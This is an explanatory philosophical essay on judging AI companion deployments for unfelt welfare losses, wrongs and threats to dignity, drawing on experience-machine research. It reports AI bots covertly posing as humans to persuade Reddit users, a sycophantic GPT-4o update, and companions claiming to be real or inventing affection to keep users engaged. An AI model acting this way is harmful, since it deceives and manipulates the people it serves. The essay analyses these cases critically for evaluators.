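# Evaluating AI deployments for harms to dignity and authenticity that users may not report

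## What is a harm that a satisfied user does not report?

People who evaluate AI companions, care robots and chatbots mostly ask whether users are safe, like the product and feel better for using it. Some critics object that a system can deceive a user about what it is, serve a company's ends at her expense, or replace people who would otherwise have visited her, and that this matters even if she is content. Their opponents reply that a competent adult who is satisfied with a machine should have the final say about it, and that overruling her in the name of her dignity is itself disrespectful.

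The dispute matters in practice to evaluators, the researchers, care providers, regulators, funders and developers who must judge a deployment. A deployment is an AI system in use by particular people in a particular setting, as distinct from the model alone.

An 84-year-old woman who lives alone might talk to a companion robot every day, say she is happy with it, and see fewer visitors than she did before it came. There may be nothing wrong. Her friends are old too, and some may have died or stopped driving, in which case the robot is making up for lost company rather than causing the loss. But her son may have stopped visiting on Sundays because he knows she has company. She may believe that the robot misses her when she is out. Or she may be less happy than she says. Each of these last three possibilities supports a different complaint, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

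### Welfare, and three accounts of it

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person, which is different from moral goodness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, a gift to charity may be morally good, but whether giving it was good for the giver is still an open question.

Welfarism is the view that outcomes should be judged only by the welfare of those affected. *Welfarism* (Holtug, 2003) quotes the economist Amartya Sen's 1979 formulation, on which judgements of how good one state of affairs is relative to another must be "based exclusively on, and taken as an increasing function of," the individual utilities in those states. A state is therefore better if one person's welfare is higher and nobody else's is lower. If each person fares equally well in two states, the states are equally good, whatever else differs between them. So if the woman and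 everyone around her would fare just as well with a robot that feigns affection as with one that does not, a welfarist ranks neither state above the other. Holtug points out that Sen elsewhere conflates this view with the stronger claim that only individual utilities have intrinsic value. The two claims can differ on whether equality matters in itself, but both imply that neither robot makes for a better state.

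All of this leaves open what welfare is. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three families, following Derek Parfit's division of 1984.

A hedonist holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. If the woman's days are as pleasant as she says, the robot has not harmed her, unless the lost visits would have been more pleasant. Her saying "I am happy with it" does not rule that out, because it does not compare life with the robot to life with the visits. A researcher could test this by asking about her mood several times a day, on days with and without visitors. But a hedonist cannot accept that the robot's lack of feeling for her makes her worse off in itself. The best-known argument against hedonism is the experience machine, an imagined device that gives its user whatever experiences she would most value, without her knowing that a machine produces them.

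Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, so the robot's effect on the woman's welfare depends on her desires. She is worse off than she thinks if she wants somebody to care how her day went and wrongly believes that the robot does, but not if she only wants a pleasant voice in the kitchen. Some desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if she were fully informed. They are partly motivated by cases like that of a young monk, an orphan raised in a monastery, who chooses to stay because he has no conception of life outside as a cook or gardener. His preference is a candidate for an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting to a narrow set of options. This view gives a critic of the robot only limited support, because on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, the desires that count must be ones the person actually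 has. If the woman has truly stopped wanting visitors, a visit is not good for her now just because she would want one if she knew more.

Objective list theories hold that some things, usually including friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. On this view, losing human company is bad for the woman however she feels about it. Critics find this elitist. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid theory, on which friendship benefits her only if she also enjoys or wants it. Since she is indifferent to visitors, losing their company would then not be bad for her. Even the unmodified theory does not imply that anyone may take the robot away, because her life could be going worse without anyone having the right to interfere.

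An evaluator who says that the contented woman is worse off must therefore provide both a theory of welfare under which that could be true and a fact about her life that makes it true.

### Three complaints under one label

"Non-welfarist harm" is a common label for alleged harms to dignity or authenticity. Dignity is the standing of a person to whom others owe respect. Authenticity means either that a relationship is what it appears to be or that a person's choices and self-image are her own. The label conflates three complaints.

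One such harm is an unfelt welfare loss, in which a person's life goes worse for her although it does not feel worse. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, describes a man who spends thirty years founding and building an institution. A month before his death, it collapses and he is personally disgraced. His friends hide the news, and he dies contented. Feinberg thinks it hardly controversial that the man's interests were grievously harmed. He explains this with W. D. Ross's distinction between fulfilment and satisfaction. A want is fulfilled when the thing wanted comes about, and satisfied when the person has the pleasant feeling of believing that it has. Either can occur without the other. Feinberg argues that people are mostly after the fulfilment, and that the pleasure is "a welcome dividend."

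Suppose a man has worked for years on a novel and badly wants it to be good. A chatbot praises every draft, and he is delighted with it, but the book is poor. On a desire theory, he is harmed because he has lost something he cares about, whereas on hedonism he is not harmed, at least until rejections make him unhappy. Feinberg would add that the man has a stake in the book's quality only if his desire is stable and he has invested himself in it. A football fan may intensely want a victory and still have no interest, in this sense, in the result.

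Someone can also wrong a user without making anyone's life go worse. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, quotes a case from Arthur Ripstein. While you are out, a man lets himself into your home without damaging the lock, naps in your bed wearing a hairnet and lint-free pajamas, and leaves everything clean. He has plainly wronged you, even though he has not harmed you in any ordinary sense.

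University of Zurich researchers ran an experiment, made public in April 2025, that is close to an AI counterpart. Over about four months, their AI-run accounts posted 1,783 comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The researchers counted "deltas", which users award to commenters who change or seriously challenge their views. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that comments tailored to the particular user had the highest success rate, 18 percent, and that the users noticed nothing. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* revealed that the bots had posed as, among others, a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counselor.

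A user who gave a bot a delta indicated that he had got what he came for. Reddit's chief legal officer nevertheless called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level," as quoted in The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The researchers defended the project by its outcomes, saying that the benefits outweighed the risks. Their critics argued that users had a right to a forum free of bots and based on consent. On a desire theory, though, a user who wanted to argue with people, and thought he was doing so, also suffered a loss he did not feel, so the case is not purely about rights.

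A person may also feel a harm and not report it. The woman of 84 may find the robot's voice frightening at night but tell the care worker who installed it that it is lovely, perhaps out of politeness, or because she depends on that worker and is afraid of losing the rest of her help. A user with dementia may be distressed at three o'clock and not remember it at five. These are all harms to welfare, and a hedonist would count every one. The only fault is in the self-report, meaning what users say about their own experience, satisfaction or treatment.

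| Complaint | AI example | Evidence that could support it | Evidence that could count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfelt welfare loss | A chatbot praises a poor novel | The user's aims, as he stated them before use; an independent check on whether they came true | He never had the aim, or he has achieved it |
| Wrong without welfare loss | Bots pose as people in a forum | Records of what the operator concealed and whether it asked permission | Users knew the relevant facts and freely agreed |
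| Felt but unreported harm | A frightened user praises the robot to her care worker | Observation during use; private interviews by someone independent of the provider | Observers and private answers agree with what she told the care worker |

Evidence about the first two rows can establish the facts that a complaint relies on. Argument is still needed to decide whether a happy man loses something by not achieving an aim, or whether concealment wrongs a user who benefited from it.

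### Can a harm leave welfare untouched?

Some philosophers would reject the phrase "non-welfarist harm." Feinberg defines harming a person as thwarting one of her interests. A person has an interest in something when she stands to gain or lose by how it turns out, and her well-being characteristically consists in the advance of such interests. Johansson and Risberg tie harm to well-being more directly in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, arguing that for an event to harm someone is for it to adversely affect her well-being. If either definition is right, a "harm" with no effect on welfare is a contradiction in terms.

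Under both definitions, a person can be harmed without feeling it. Feinberg's examples include a libel that circulates in a remote part of the country and never reaches its victim, a spouse's secret affair, and a trespasser who takes a single unobserved step inside a landowner's gate. Feinberg says the trespasser invades an interest in exclusive possession, though he allows that one may doubt whether such interests are rational. Ripstein says the sleeper in the bed does no harm at all. The two acts are much alike, and the verdicts differ because Feinberg is readier than Ripstein to count something as an interest.

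David Owens attributes interests to people even more freely, to explain how a harmless act can be a wrong. He proposes that people have an interest in its being wrong for others to act on them without their consent. On his account, the sleeper who enters uninvited need not set back any interest. The entry is a wrong because a social convention makes it one, and that convention serves the interest Owens proposes. Healey objects that this explains nothing. Someone could equally claim that a man wrongs a woman on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme, because she has an interest in his not singing it. Until somebody shows how the singing could make her life go worse, "interest" is only a placeholder. The same objection applies to an evaluator who asserts that users have an interest in not being deceived by machines and then cites the deception as proof of harm.

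One could also keep the word "harm" by redefining it. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, describes and criticises Seana Shiffrin's account, which defines a harm as a condition that clashes severely with a person's will and does not compare levels of welfare. A contented user feels no clash, but one might say that she would object if she knew. Rabenberg's counterexamples make Shiffrin's account hard to accept as a general definition. A parent who orders a child out of the mud thwarts the child's will without harming her, and mice can be harmed even though they probably have no wills.

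It is simpler to speak of wrongs. Feinberg's later book *Harm to Others* (1984) already distinguishes them from harms. *Taming the Beast*, Henberg's review of the book, explains that Feinberg wants the criminal law to prohibit only those setbacks to interests that are also wrongs, and that a person is wronged when someone violates her rights in a morally indefensible way. It is therefore consistent to find a wrong without a harm, or the reverse. In the earlier essay, Feinberg suggests that a liberal may need the principle that infringing someone's autonomy is seriously wrongful when it does at most trivial harm.

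Wrongs of this kind can still depend on people's interests. Healey uses T. M. Scanlon's model, in which an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. You can reasonably reject a principle that lets strangers use your bed, because you have interests in privacy and autonomy. The sleeper then wrongs you by breaking a rule that those interests support, even if he doesn't set any of them back. Someone could argue in the same way against a principle that lets companies pass off machines as people whenever it suits them. A user could then have a complaint about a deception that didn't set back her interests.

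A strict welfarist can reply that the harmless deception makes the world no worse, and he can grant that it wronged the user only if he judges acts by something besides their outcomes. The critic then has to name the rule that the deployment broke and say why users could reasonably reject any rule permitting what it did. A satisfied user's consent still matters to that argument. If the woman knows what the robot is and what its maker gains from her, and freely agrees, she has given up most of the complaints that anyone could make on her behalf.

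### What ratings and preference data leave out

Developers commonly evaluate their systems with ratings, retention (whether users come back) and preference data (which of two answers people choose). Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, lists engagement time and thumbs up or down among the signals that OpenAI collects in A/B tests, which give different versions of a model to different users. In 2025 OpenAI had to explain why its checks had not stopped a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter people. It wrote that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The novelist with the poor book would have been one of these satisfied testers. OpenAI added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

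The problem extends beyond flattery. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the model that researchers most often use to infer what people value from their choices: P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]). The probability that a person picks option c grows with its expected utility U, and β sets how reliably she picks the better option. A developer observes the choices and infers U from them, so a fact that doesn't change the choices doesn't change the inferred U. A man who wrongly believes his novel is good gives the same rating as a man whose novel is good, and a user persuaded by a bot posing as a person gives the same rating as one persuaded by a person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that aggregated preferences may fail to track either welfare or what is normatively acceptable. Unfelt losses would be failures to track welfare, and wrongs would be failures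 to track what is acceptable. Collecting more ratings does not help, because none of the raters knows the missing fact. The harm to a frightened user who praises her robot is easier to discover, because she knows what is wrong and might tell someone she did not depend on.

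## Does the experience machine show that more than experience matters?

The man who wrongly believes that his novel is good has lost something only if his welfare depends on more than how his life feels to him. Philosophers long thought that Robert Nozick's experience machine showed that it does, because most people say they would refuse the machine. Experiments since 2010 have made it much less clear why they refuse and whether they would still refuse if asked differently.

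### The machine and the reasons for refusing it

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain so that you think you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While inside, you don't know that you are in a machine. Everybody else may plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside and help.

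Nozick thinks we would refuse, and he gives three reasons. We want to do certain things, and the experience of doing them is no substitute. We want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor kind, because there is no fact about what she is like. And we want to stay open to something deeper than a world people have constructed.

He then imagines machines that would supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine turns you into whatever sort of person you want to be. He says that surely you would not use it and then enter the experience machine. A result machine produces in the real world any result that you would have produced. Nozick finds "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines, and he suggests that people want to live their own lives in contact with reality.

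In 1989 Nozick revised the thought experiment so that the stay in the machine lasts for life and the operators are friendly beings from another galaxy. He also added an example that needs no machine. Few parents would wish their child a life of great satisfaction that rested on deceptions the child would never detect, with critics and friends who only pretend to admire his art and a spouse who has secret affairs. Nozick concludes that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, which is a stronger claim than that most people happen to want it. A desire theorist cannot accept this conclusion. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, a desire theory implies that the few people who do want to plug in would have better lives inside.

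### The argument in steps

Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out what they regard as perhaps the best version of the argument against hedonism. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. Life in the machine would feel much better than life in reality.
2. When told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality.
3. The best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to these people for its own sake.
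4. The best explanation of its mattering to them is that contact with reality is good for a person in itself.
5. If hedonism is true, nothing is good or bad for a person in itself except how her experiences feel.
6. So it is reasonable to believe that hedonism is false.

Nozick stipulates premise 1, but some philosophers resist it. Ben Bramble objected in 2016 that artificial intelligence was too primitive in its language and facial expressions to supply the full pleasures of love and friendship. He also worried that a machine that wipes your memory might in effect kill you. Felipe de Brigard and Dan Weijers attack premises 2 and 3. They argue that the preference for reality shrinks or disappears when the story changes in ways that should not matter, and that a bias explains much of it. Matthew Silverstein also attacks premise 3, arguing that pleasure has shaped all our desires, including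 the desire to stay out of the machine. Sharon Hewitt attacks premise 4. She argues that our unreflective judgements are poor evidence of what is good in itself because we cannot see where they come from.

Silverstein's objection is the weakest of these. People who refuse the machine knowingly choose the less pleasant option, and he can explain that only by assuming a hidden desire for pleasure that nobody has demonstrated. The attack on premises 2 and 3 is more serious because it rests on experiments.

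### Asking the question differently

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's case to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 preferred reality. These answers may be weaker support for premise 2 than they seem, because according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused the machine had disregarded some part of the story. A typical mistake is to worry that the machine will break down, although the story stipulates that it works perfectly. Philosophical training does not seem to help. Guido Löhr found failures of imagination in 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality and in 39 percent of the laypeople who did.

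A different worry is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. As evidence, Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes an experiment in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then let them swap freely. Only about 10 percent did. In another study, most electricity customers preferred the service they already had, whether it was reliable and expensive or unreliable and cheap. Someone who turns down the experience machine might likewise want to keep the life she knows, whether or not it is real.

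De Brigard (2010) tested this by reversing the story in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* He told students to imagine that their lives so far had been a computer simulation and asked whether they wanted to leave it. Each version went to 24 students. Vlad gives the full results in *Re-examining Nozick's Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions*. When real life was a cell in a maximum-security prison, 87 percent chose to stay in the simulation. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 percent stayed. With no description of real life, 46 percent stayed, and that rose to 59 percent when de Brigard added that life outside was nothing like the life they had known.

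The often-cited finding that only 13 percent chose reality once the machine was the status quo comes from the version in which reality was prison, which most people would avoid whatever they thought of hedonism. In the version that did not describe life outside the machine, slightly more than half chose reality. Far more should have stayed if people cared only about keeping what they had, and far more should have left if they cared greatly about reality. Both motives probably influence people, though 24 students per version are too few to show how much.

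Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, adds that the reversal makes status quo bias favour the machine rather than removing it. Weijers agreed, and wrote a scenario meant to be neutral. A stranger named Boris learns that all his life he has been switched in and out of an experience machine without noticing, and has spent half his life in it. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened there. He must now choose the machine or reality for good, and he will not remember choosing. Participants had to ignore the effects on everyone else and say what was best for Boris. Of roughly 80 students, 54.5 percent chose the machine.

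The status quo accounts for only part of the shift from Nozick's case. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) breaks the shift into steps. The largest came from removing distractions from the story while still asking people about their own lives, which raised acceptance from 16 percent to about a third. Asking about a stranger added 12 points, and giving the stranger a past divided between the machine and reality added 12 more.

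Weijers concluded that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism. He is right that 45 percent for reality falls well short of the vast majority that premise 2 requires. But the near tie is awkward for hedonists too, because the students read that experiences in the machine were "vastly more enjoyable." On a hedonist view, the machine was the obvious choice, yet almost half of them chose reality. Rowland suggests that many people hold a mixed view, on which reality is good for us but a large gain in pleasure can outweigh it. This would also explain why de Brigard's students were much more willing to leave the simulation for Monaco than for prison.

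Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, replaced the machine with less outlandish devices, including an "experience pill." Acceptance rose from 29 percent for the machine to 53 percent for the pill. Some people had probably been put off by the tank and electrodes, but the pill also differs from the machine in changing how a person feels without changing what she perceives. Someone who takes it still has real friends and a real job, so she can accept it and care about reality as much as Nozick does.

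### Are people refusing to lose reality, or each other?

Basil Smith argued in 2011 that surveys cannot test the experience machine, because a respondent who ticks a box is not facing the decision and cannot adopt the state of mind of someone who is. The Internet Encyclopedia replies that a calm respondent may judge better than a frightened one. Smith's objection is also risky for Nozick's defenders, because Nozick's argument relies on what readers say they would do. If hypothetical answers are worthless, the experiments do not count against premise 2, but readers' answers do not support it either.

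Smith's other objection, that students who left de Brigard's simulation would lose everyone they knew, has held up better. When Smith put a similar case to a more varied group of people in two countries and stressed that leaving would mean starting their lives afresh, 71 percent chose to stay in the machine, perhaps for their friends and families. Weijers conceded that this difference between leaving and staying could exaggerate status quo bias in de Brigard's results, and he tested it in 2018.

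Weijers gave 140 American online workers a hypothetical offer of a permanent place in a machine where they would meet "enhanced versions" of all their favourite people, but nobody real. Forty-two percent said they should accept. Another 101 people read the same offer, but were also told that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and were permanently out of reach. In this group, 68 percent accepted. Weijers infers that reality is about half as valuable to people once they have lost their existing relationships.

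A hedonist can explain that difference, since life outside would be lonely with everyone gone, but has more trouble explaining why 58 percent of the first group said no. The machine offered them the full experience of friendship, with improvements. If they refused because they wanted their actual friends, they wanted something beyond the experience, and critics of AI companions say users are missing that same thing. Some may have been thinking of their duties, though, despite being told not to.

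### Two lives that feel the same

Some philosophers avoid asking who would plug in. Eden Lin asks us to compare two people whose entire lives are identical in experience, although one lives in reality and the other in a machine. Nobody depends on or cares about the person in the machine. Lin argues that the life in reality is higher in welfare, and that hedonism is false because it implies otherwise. Neither person changes his situation, so a preference for the status quo can't explain the judgment.

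Shelly Kagan had already described a similar pair. Two businessmen die believing that they had loving families, successful companies and the respect of their communities. One was right, but the other's wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbours were using him, and his partner had stolen so much that the company was about to fail. The two men felt equally happy throughout, yet most people think the deceived man had the worse life.

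Rowland tested this kind of comparison with 81 online workers. He changed the story of Boris so that his life would be equally long and happy in either option, and 73 of the 81 chose reality for him. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that Rowland gave people no way to say that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this objection: people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the options, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

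Weijers and Nicholls have a better objection, which they call the freebie problem. When two lives feel the same but only one has contact with reality, that contact is a free extra. Anyone who is less than completely certain that only experience matters should take it, in case reality matters too. The same method would seem to refute almost any theory of welfare. Suppose someone believes that only satisfied desires make a life go well, and you offer her two lives with equally many satisfied desires, one cheerful and one gloomy. She should pick the cheerful one for the same reason.

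The objection weakens Rowland's experiment more than Lin's argument. Rowland asked what Boris should choose, and a cautious hedonist could choose reality as insurance. Lin's premise is that one life is better than the other, which the cautious hedonist would still doubt. Weijers and Nicholls reply that judging which life to choose and judging which is better amount to the same thing in most cases, but the two judgements can differ. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise a different doubt about these comparisons. The life lived in reality may contribute something to the world, and we may mistake the moral credit we give it for welfare.

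An experiment has to put a price on reality, so that people don't choose it merely because it is free. *Red or Blue Pill?* (Arrieta and Bolte, 2023) describes an experiment that does this. Participants decide on behalf of a man called Alex, who is about to receive two books by the economists Paul Milgrom and Alvin Roth. Alex wants the copies with genuine handwritten notes from both economists. The alternative is a set with fake notes that nobody could tell from the real ones. Participants say how much of Alex's surprise cash bonus, up to $50, they would give up so that he gets the genuine notes. They answer once assuming he will learn which set he has, and once assuming he never will.

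Arrieta Zefferino reports results from this method of choosing for others in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*. Forty-two percent of participants treated welfare as independent of what the person believes, 22 percent treated it as wholly determined by his beliefs, and 29 percent cared about both his beliefs and the facts. This is probably the best evidence so far that most people think someone can lose out without knowing it, because the participants made a real trade-off about an ordinary object rather than an imaginary machine. It does not prove that Alex is worse off with the fakes. Some participants may have been paying out of respect for his wishes, without thinking the genuine notes would benefit him.

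Other recent work has not settled the matter. In 2021, K. Inglis asked people at a Chinese university whether a future in which every sentient being was hooked up to a constant, heroin-like pleasure would be good and worth aiming for, and only 5.3 percent said yes. But the question was about the future of the world, so a person could answer no on moral grounds. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse to enter the experience machine.

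### How much of this carries over to AI companions?

Everything a person in the tank believes about her surroundings is false. Most users of AI companions know they are talking to software, and a user who knows this and enjoys the conversation has not been cut off from reality in Nozick's sense. But users do not always keep this fact in mind. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), many participants said that their companions had claimed to be "real." Some companions invented experiences, as if they lived in the same world as the user, and one participant found a companion's assurances of love very convincing. Users who know that a companion is an AI can also make other mistakes, such as believing that it misses them.

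*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of intimate relationships with chatbots, describes users raising Nozick's question by asking whether "fake" matters if the experience feels real. It treats authenticity as something that grows gradually through daily routine and the companion's fit with the user's memories. This describes how authentic the relationship feels, but Nozick argued in 1989 that the experience machine could supply a feeling of being connected to reality as easily as any other feeling. A high score for perceived authenticity therefore cannot show that a relationship is what it appears to be.

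The second difference is that people use companions for part of the day and can stop. Nozick objected to spending a whole life in the machine, but he wrote that temporary use might teach people something, or give pleasures that would be "quite acceptable in limited doses."

Vlad thinks this is where the danger lies. Her revised machine offers sessions of an hour or two. Users remember their real lives, can leave whenever they like and can ask for longer sessions, and the device no longer looks frightening. She expects that far more people would accept it. They would try it out of curiosity, come back to unwind, and begin to find ordinary life dull. Some would neglect their families and friends, become lonely, and return to the machine for relief, still confident that they could stop. Vlad argues that the companion app Replika fits this model well.

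Vlad tested none of this on users, and she allows that people with reliable support or firm values may stay anchored in real life. A hedonist could accept every step of her argument, unlike Nozick's. If heavy use leaves people isolated and miserable, it harms them on any theory of welfare, and an evaluator can look for the decline by following users over time. Nozick's argument is needed only to show harm to a user who slides into heavy use and stays happy.

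A third difference is that companion users still act in the real world. They tell the chatbot true things about their day, and they may use its advice at work the next morning. Nozick's result machine is sometimes a closer comparison than the tank. If a man wants to write a novel himself and a chatbot writes it for him, people can read the novel, but he has not done what he wanted to do.

Kagan's businessman is the best comparison for the man whose chatbot merely praises his bad drafts. Both live in the real world and are wrong about something central to their lives. But the people around the businessman are exploiting him, so our sense that something is wrong may be a response to how they treat him rather than a judgement about his welfare. Feinberg offers a better test, in which a man dies happy because his friends, out of kindness, hide the collapse of his life's work. Anyone who still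 thinks that he lost something is judging his welfare, not his friends' behaviour.

In Weijers's test of relationships, most participants who read that everyone they loved had already gone into a machine thought it best to plug in. The 84-year-old woman whose friends have died is in a similar position. But if her son has stopped visiting because she has the robot, she is more like the participants who still had real people to lose. The answers suggest that people's objections to artificial company depend heavily on whether human company is still available, though they don't show how well her life is going in either case.

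Some objections to AI companions do not depend on the experience machine. Helton (2026), in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, argues that relationships with language models are bad in themselves when they mimic friendship in a certain way. She denies that they are friendships because a language model can neither care about a person for that person's own sake nor receive such care. That would be just as true for a user who understood it perfectly. Nozick relies on people's refusal of a life of undetected illusion, which lends her argument little support.

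### What an evaluator may infer

An evaluator should not cite the experience machine as proof that a contented user is worse off. Even if hedonism is false, the evaluator needs a specific fact about that user's life, such as that she believes her companion misses her when it does not. Someone can check that claim, whereas "her relationship is unreal" is too vague to check.

But a developer cannot conclude from high satisfaction that nothing is missing. That inference assumes hedonism or a similar theory, on which only mental states matter. The experiments have weakened the best-known argument against such theories, but they provide little positive reason to believe them. Even in the scenario that Weijers designed to remove bias, nearly half the students preferred a real but less pleasant life for Boris.

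Survey majorities also cannot decide an individual case. If 22 percent of people think that only beliefs matter to welfare, a given user may be one of them, and on a desire theory her welfare depends on her own wishes about the relationship. An evaluator could ask her directly, or use a disclosure test, telling her a fact about the system that she did not know and asking for her judgement again. De Brigard's reversal suggests that her answer may partly reflect what she is used to. If she has talked to a companion every day for a year, she may want to keep it partly for that reason, and someone who has never tried one may refuse partly because it is unfamiliar. It would help to ask people before they start as well as after, and to ask what they would advise a stranger to do.

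Finally, the thought experiment has no bearing on whether a company has wronged its users. Nozick's operators are benevolent, and their clients know what they are agreeing to. A company that lets a lonely man believe his chatbot loves him so that he keeps paying for it meets neither condition.

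## When does an AI system offend dignity or treat people merely as means?

When a company lets a lonely man believe his chatbot loves him, critics usually say that the company offends his dignity or uses him. They may be right even if he is happy. But an evaluator could make the same charges against almost any product she dislikes, so they need to be defined more exactly before anyone can test them.

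### Three accounts of dignity

For most of its history, "dignity" meant high rank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, the word had no settled use for a worth that all people share until about 1830 to 1850. The most famous account of such a worth came earlier, in 1785, when Immanuel Kant argued that people have a worth beyond any price because they can reason about right and wrong and set their own ends. Schroeder (2008), in *Dignity*, explains that a person cannot lose this worth, whatever she does or suffers. On this account, no robot can take away the dignity of the 84-year-old woman who talks to one every day, though other people can still fail to treat her as her dignity requires.

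The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron still understands dignity as a rank. He argues that modern societies raised everyone to the standing that once belonged to nobles, mainly by extending the nobles' rights to all. On this view, treating a person as if she belonged to a lower rank offends her dignity. A care home might do this if it sent human carers to the residents who paid extra and robots to the rest, even if the robots did the work well.

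For Stephen Darwall, dignity is the standing to make claims on other people and hold them to account. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen, 2025) retells his example of a man standing on your foot. You can tell him to get off without persuading him that the world would contain less pain if he moved, or hoping that he is fond of you. He owes you that, and probably an apology. By telling him, you also treat him as someone who can understand a claim and answer it, so each of you recognises the other. Darwall calls such claims second-personal, because one person addresses them to another. On this account, a company may offend a customer's dignity by sending her complaint to a chatbot, even if the chatbot refunds her, because nobody has acknowledged that the company wronged her.

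### Does "dignity" add anything to autonomy?

In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity "a useless concept" that means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, published by the President's Council on Bioethics, describes her examples. When people speak of dignity at the end of life, she argues, they are asking that patients make their own decisions about treatment. In other cases the word means confidentiality or a ban on abuse, and at worst it is a slogan used in place of an argument. Her criticism is fair in some AI cases. The Zurich researchers whose bots posed as people on Reddit did not ask users for permission, and calling this an offence to dignity adds little to the explanation of what was wrong.

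Schroeder replies that "dignity" has several meanings, which people confuse. Besides Kant's inalienable worth, it can mean conduct that befits a high position, good manners, or the virtue of someone who bears misfortune well. Both sides of the euthanasia debate can therefore appeal to dignity, with opponents meaning the worth that nobody can lose and campaigners for assisted dying meaning the composure that pain and incontinence can destroy. Separating the meanings clears up this confusion, but Macklin could welcome it, since people who know which meaning they intend could state it and drop the word. Answering her requires a case in which a person's autonomy is intact and something is still wrong.

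In *Dignity*, Killmister (2010) defines dignity as the capacity to uphold one's own principles and standards. A patient whom staff leave half-naked on a hospital trolley feels humiliated because he cannot keep to the standards of decency he keeps everywhere else. He may have consented to the operation, and a curtain would have spared him the humiliation without giving him any more control over it. Similarly, a woman might agree to a robot that watches for falls, but its camera might also show the night staff every trip she makes to the toilet. Although her consent form covers the pictures, an evaluator who follows Killmister would still ask what she minds other people seeing.

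This account has some awkward results because it makes dignity depend on the person's own standards. Killmister accepts that a racist patient may lose dignity when a black nurse treats him, though she thinks equality matters more. People who can no longer form principles, such as some people with severe dementia, may have no dignity of this kind, in which case other duties must protect them. Killmister also suggests, with some doubts, that people can keep an interest in avoiding humiliation even when they will never know of it. *Dignity as recognition respect*, which discusses three gravely ill infants, goes further and argues that people who are not agents can have dignity too.

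BioEdge (2026) reports a different reply to Macklin, from the philosopher Linda Barclay. Patients are often treated rudely and condescendingly, as if they were social inferiors. Barclay argues that this violates their dignity, which is a separate matter from whether their autonomy is respected. For example, a care app that addresses an 84-year-old in baby talk may still carry out every instruction she gives it. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* adds that if dignity were only autonomy, voluntary slavery would not in itself offend dignity, a conclusion few people would accept.

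Macklin could answer that "respect for persons" already covers humiliation and condescension. If so, the dispute is mostly about whether to use that term or "dignity". An evaluator can use either term, as long as she names the treatment she objects to and does not assume that a signed consent form makes it acceptable.

### When does a company use someone merely as a means?

Kant's rule is that we must treat humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, "never simply as a means" but always also as an end. The word "simply" means that people can use each other without wronging each other, as when passengers use a bus driver to get to town and she uses them to earn her wage. On Schroeder's reading, the rule forbids using people for your own purposes without their reasonable consent. A company may therefore make money from a companion app, but whether it wrongs its users depends on how it makes that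 money.

Suppose an app earns its money from adverts, so it earns more the longer people use it. A man downloads it to practise talking to people before he starts dating. He likes it, and after three months he spends two hours a night with it and has not asked anyone out.

He agreed to chat, and perhaps to see adverts. But suppose the designers found that users stay twenty minutes longer if the companion tells them it will be lonely, and kept the line for that reason. The line probably works only on people who don't see what it is for, so it would stop working if he understood it well enough to consent. The company is then using his kindness without his consent, even if he enjoys the extra twenty minutes.

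A clause in the terms of service is weak evidence that a user knows the operator's purpose. It would be better to ask a sample of users how the operator makes money from them and compare their answers with its financial accounts.

The user can leave in seconds by deleting the app, but he would lose three months of shared history and a companion he has come to care about. The more the company has encouraged that attachment, the less his staying shows that he agrees to the arrangement.

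Kant's rule also requires the company to treat him as an end, and his own goal was to start dating. The company gives that goal some weight if it asks him now and then whether the practice is helping, or if it enforces a time limit he has set even though this loses money. An evaluator could look in the company's records for a decision to accept shorter sessions because they served users better.

Martha Nussbaum's 1995 essay *Objectification* provides a second checklist. It names seven ways of treating a person as a thing, and each has a possible counterpart in the app.

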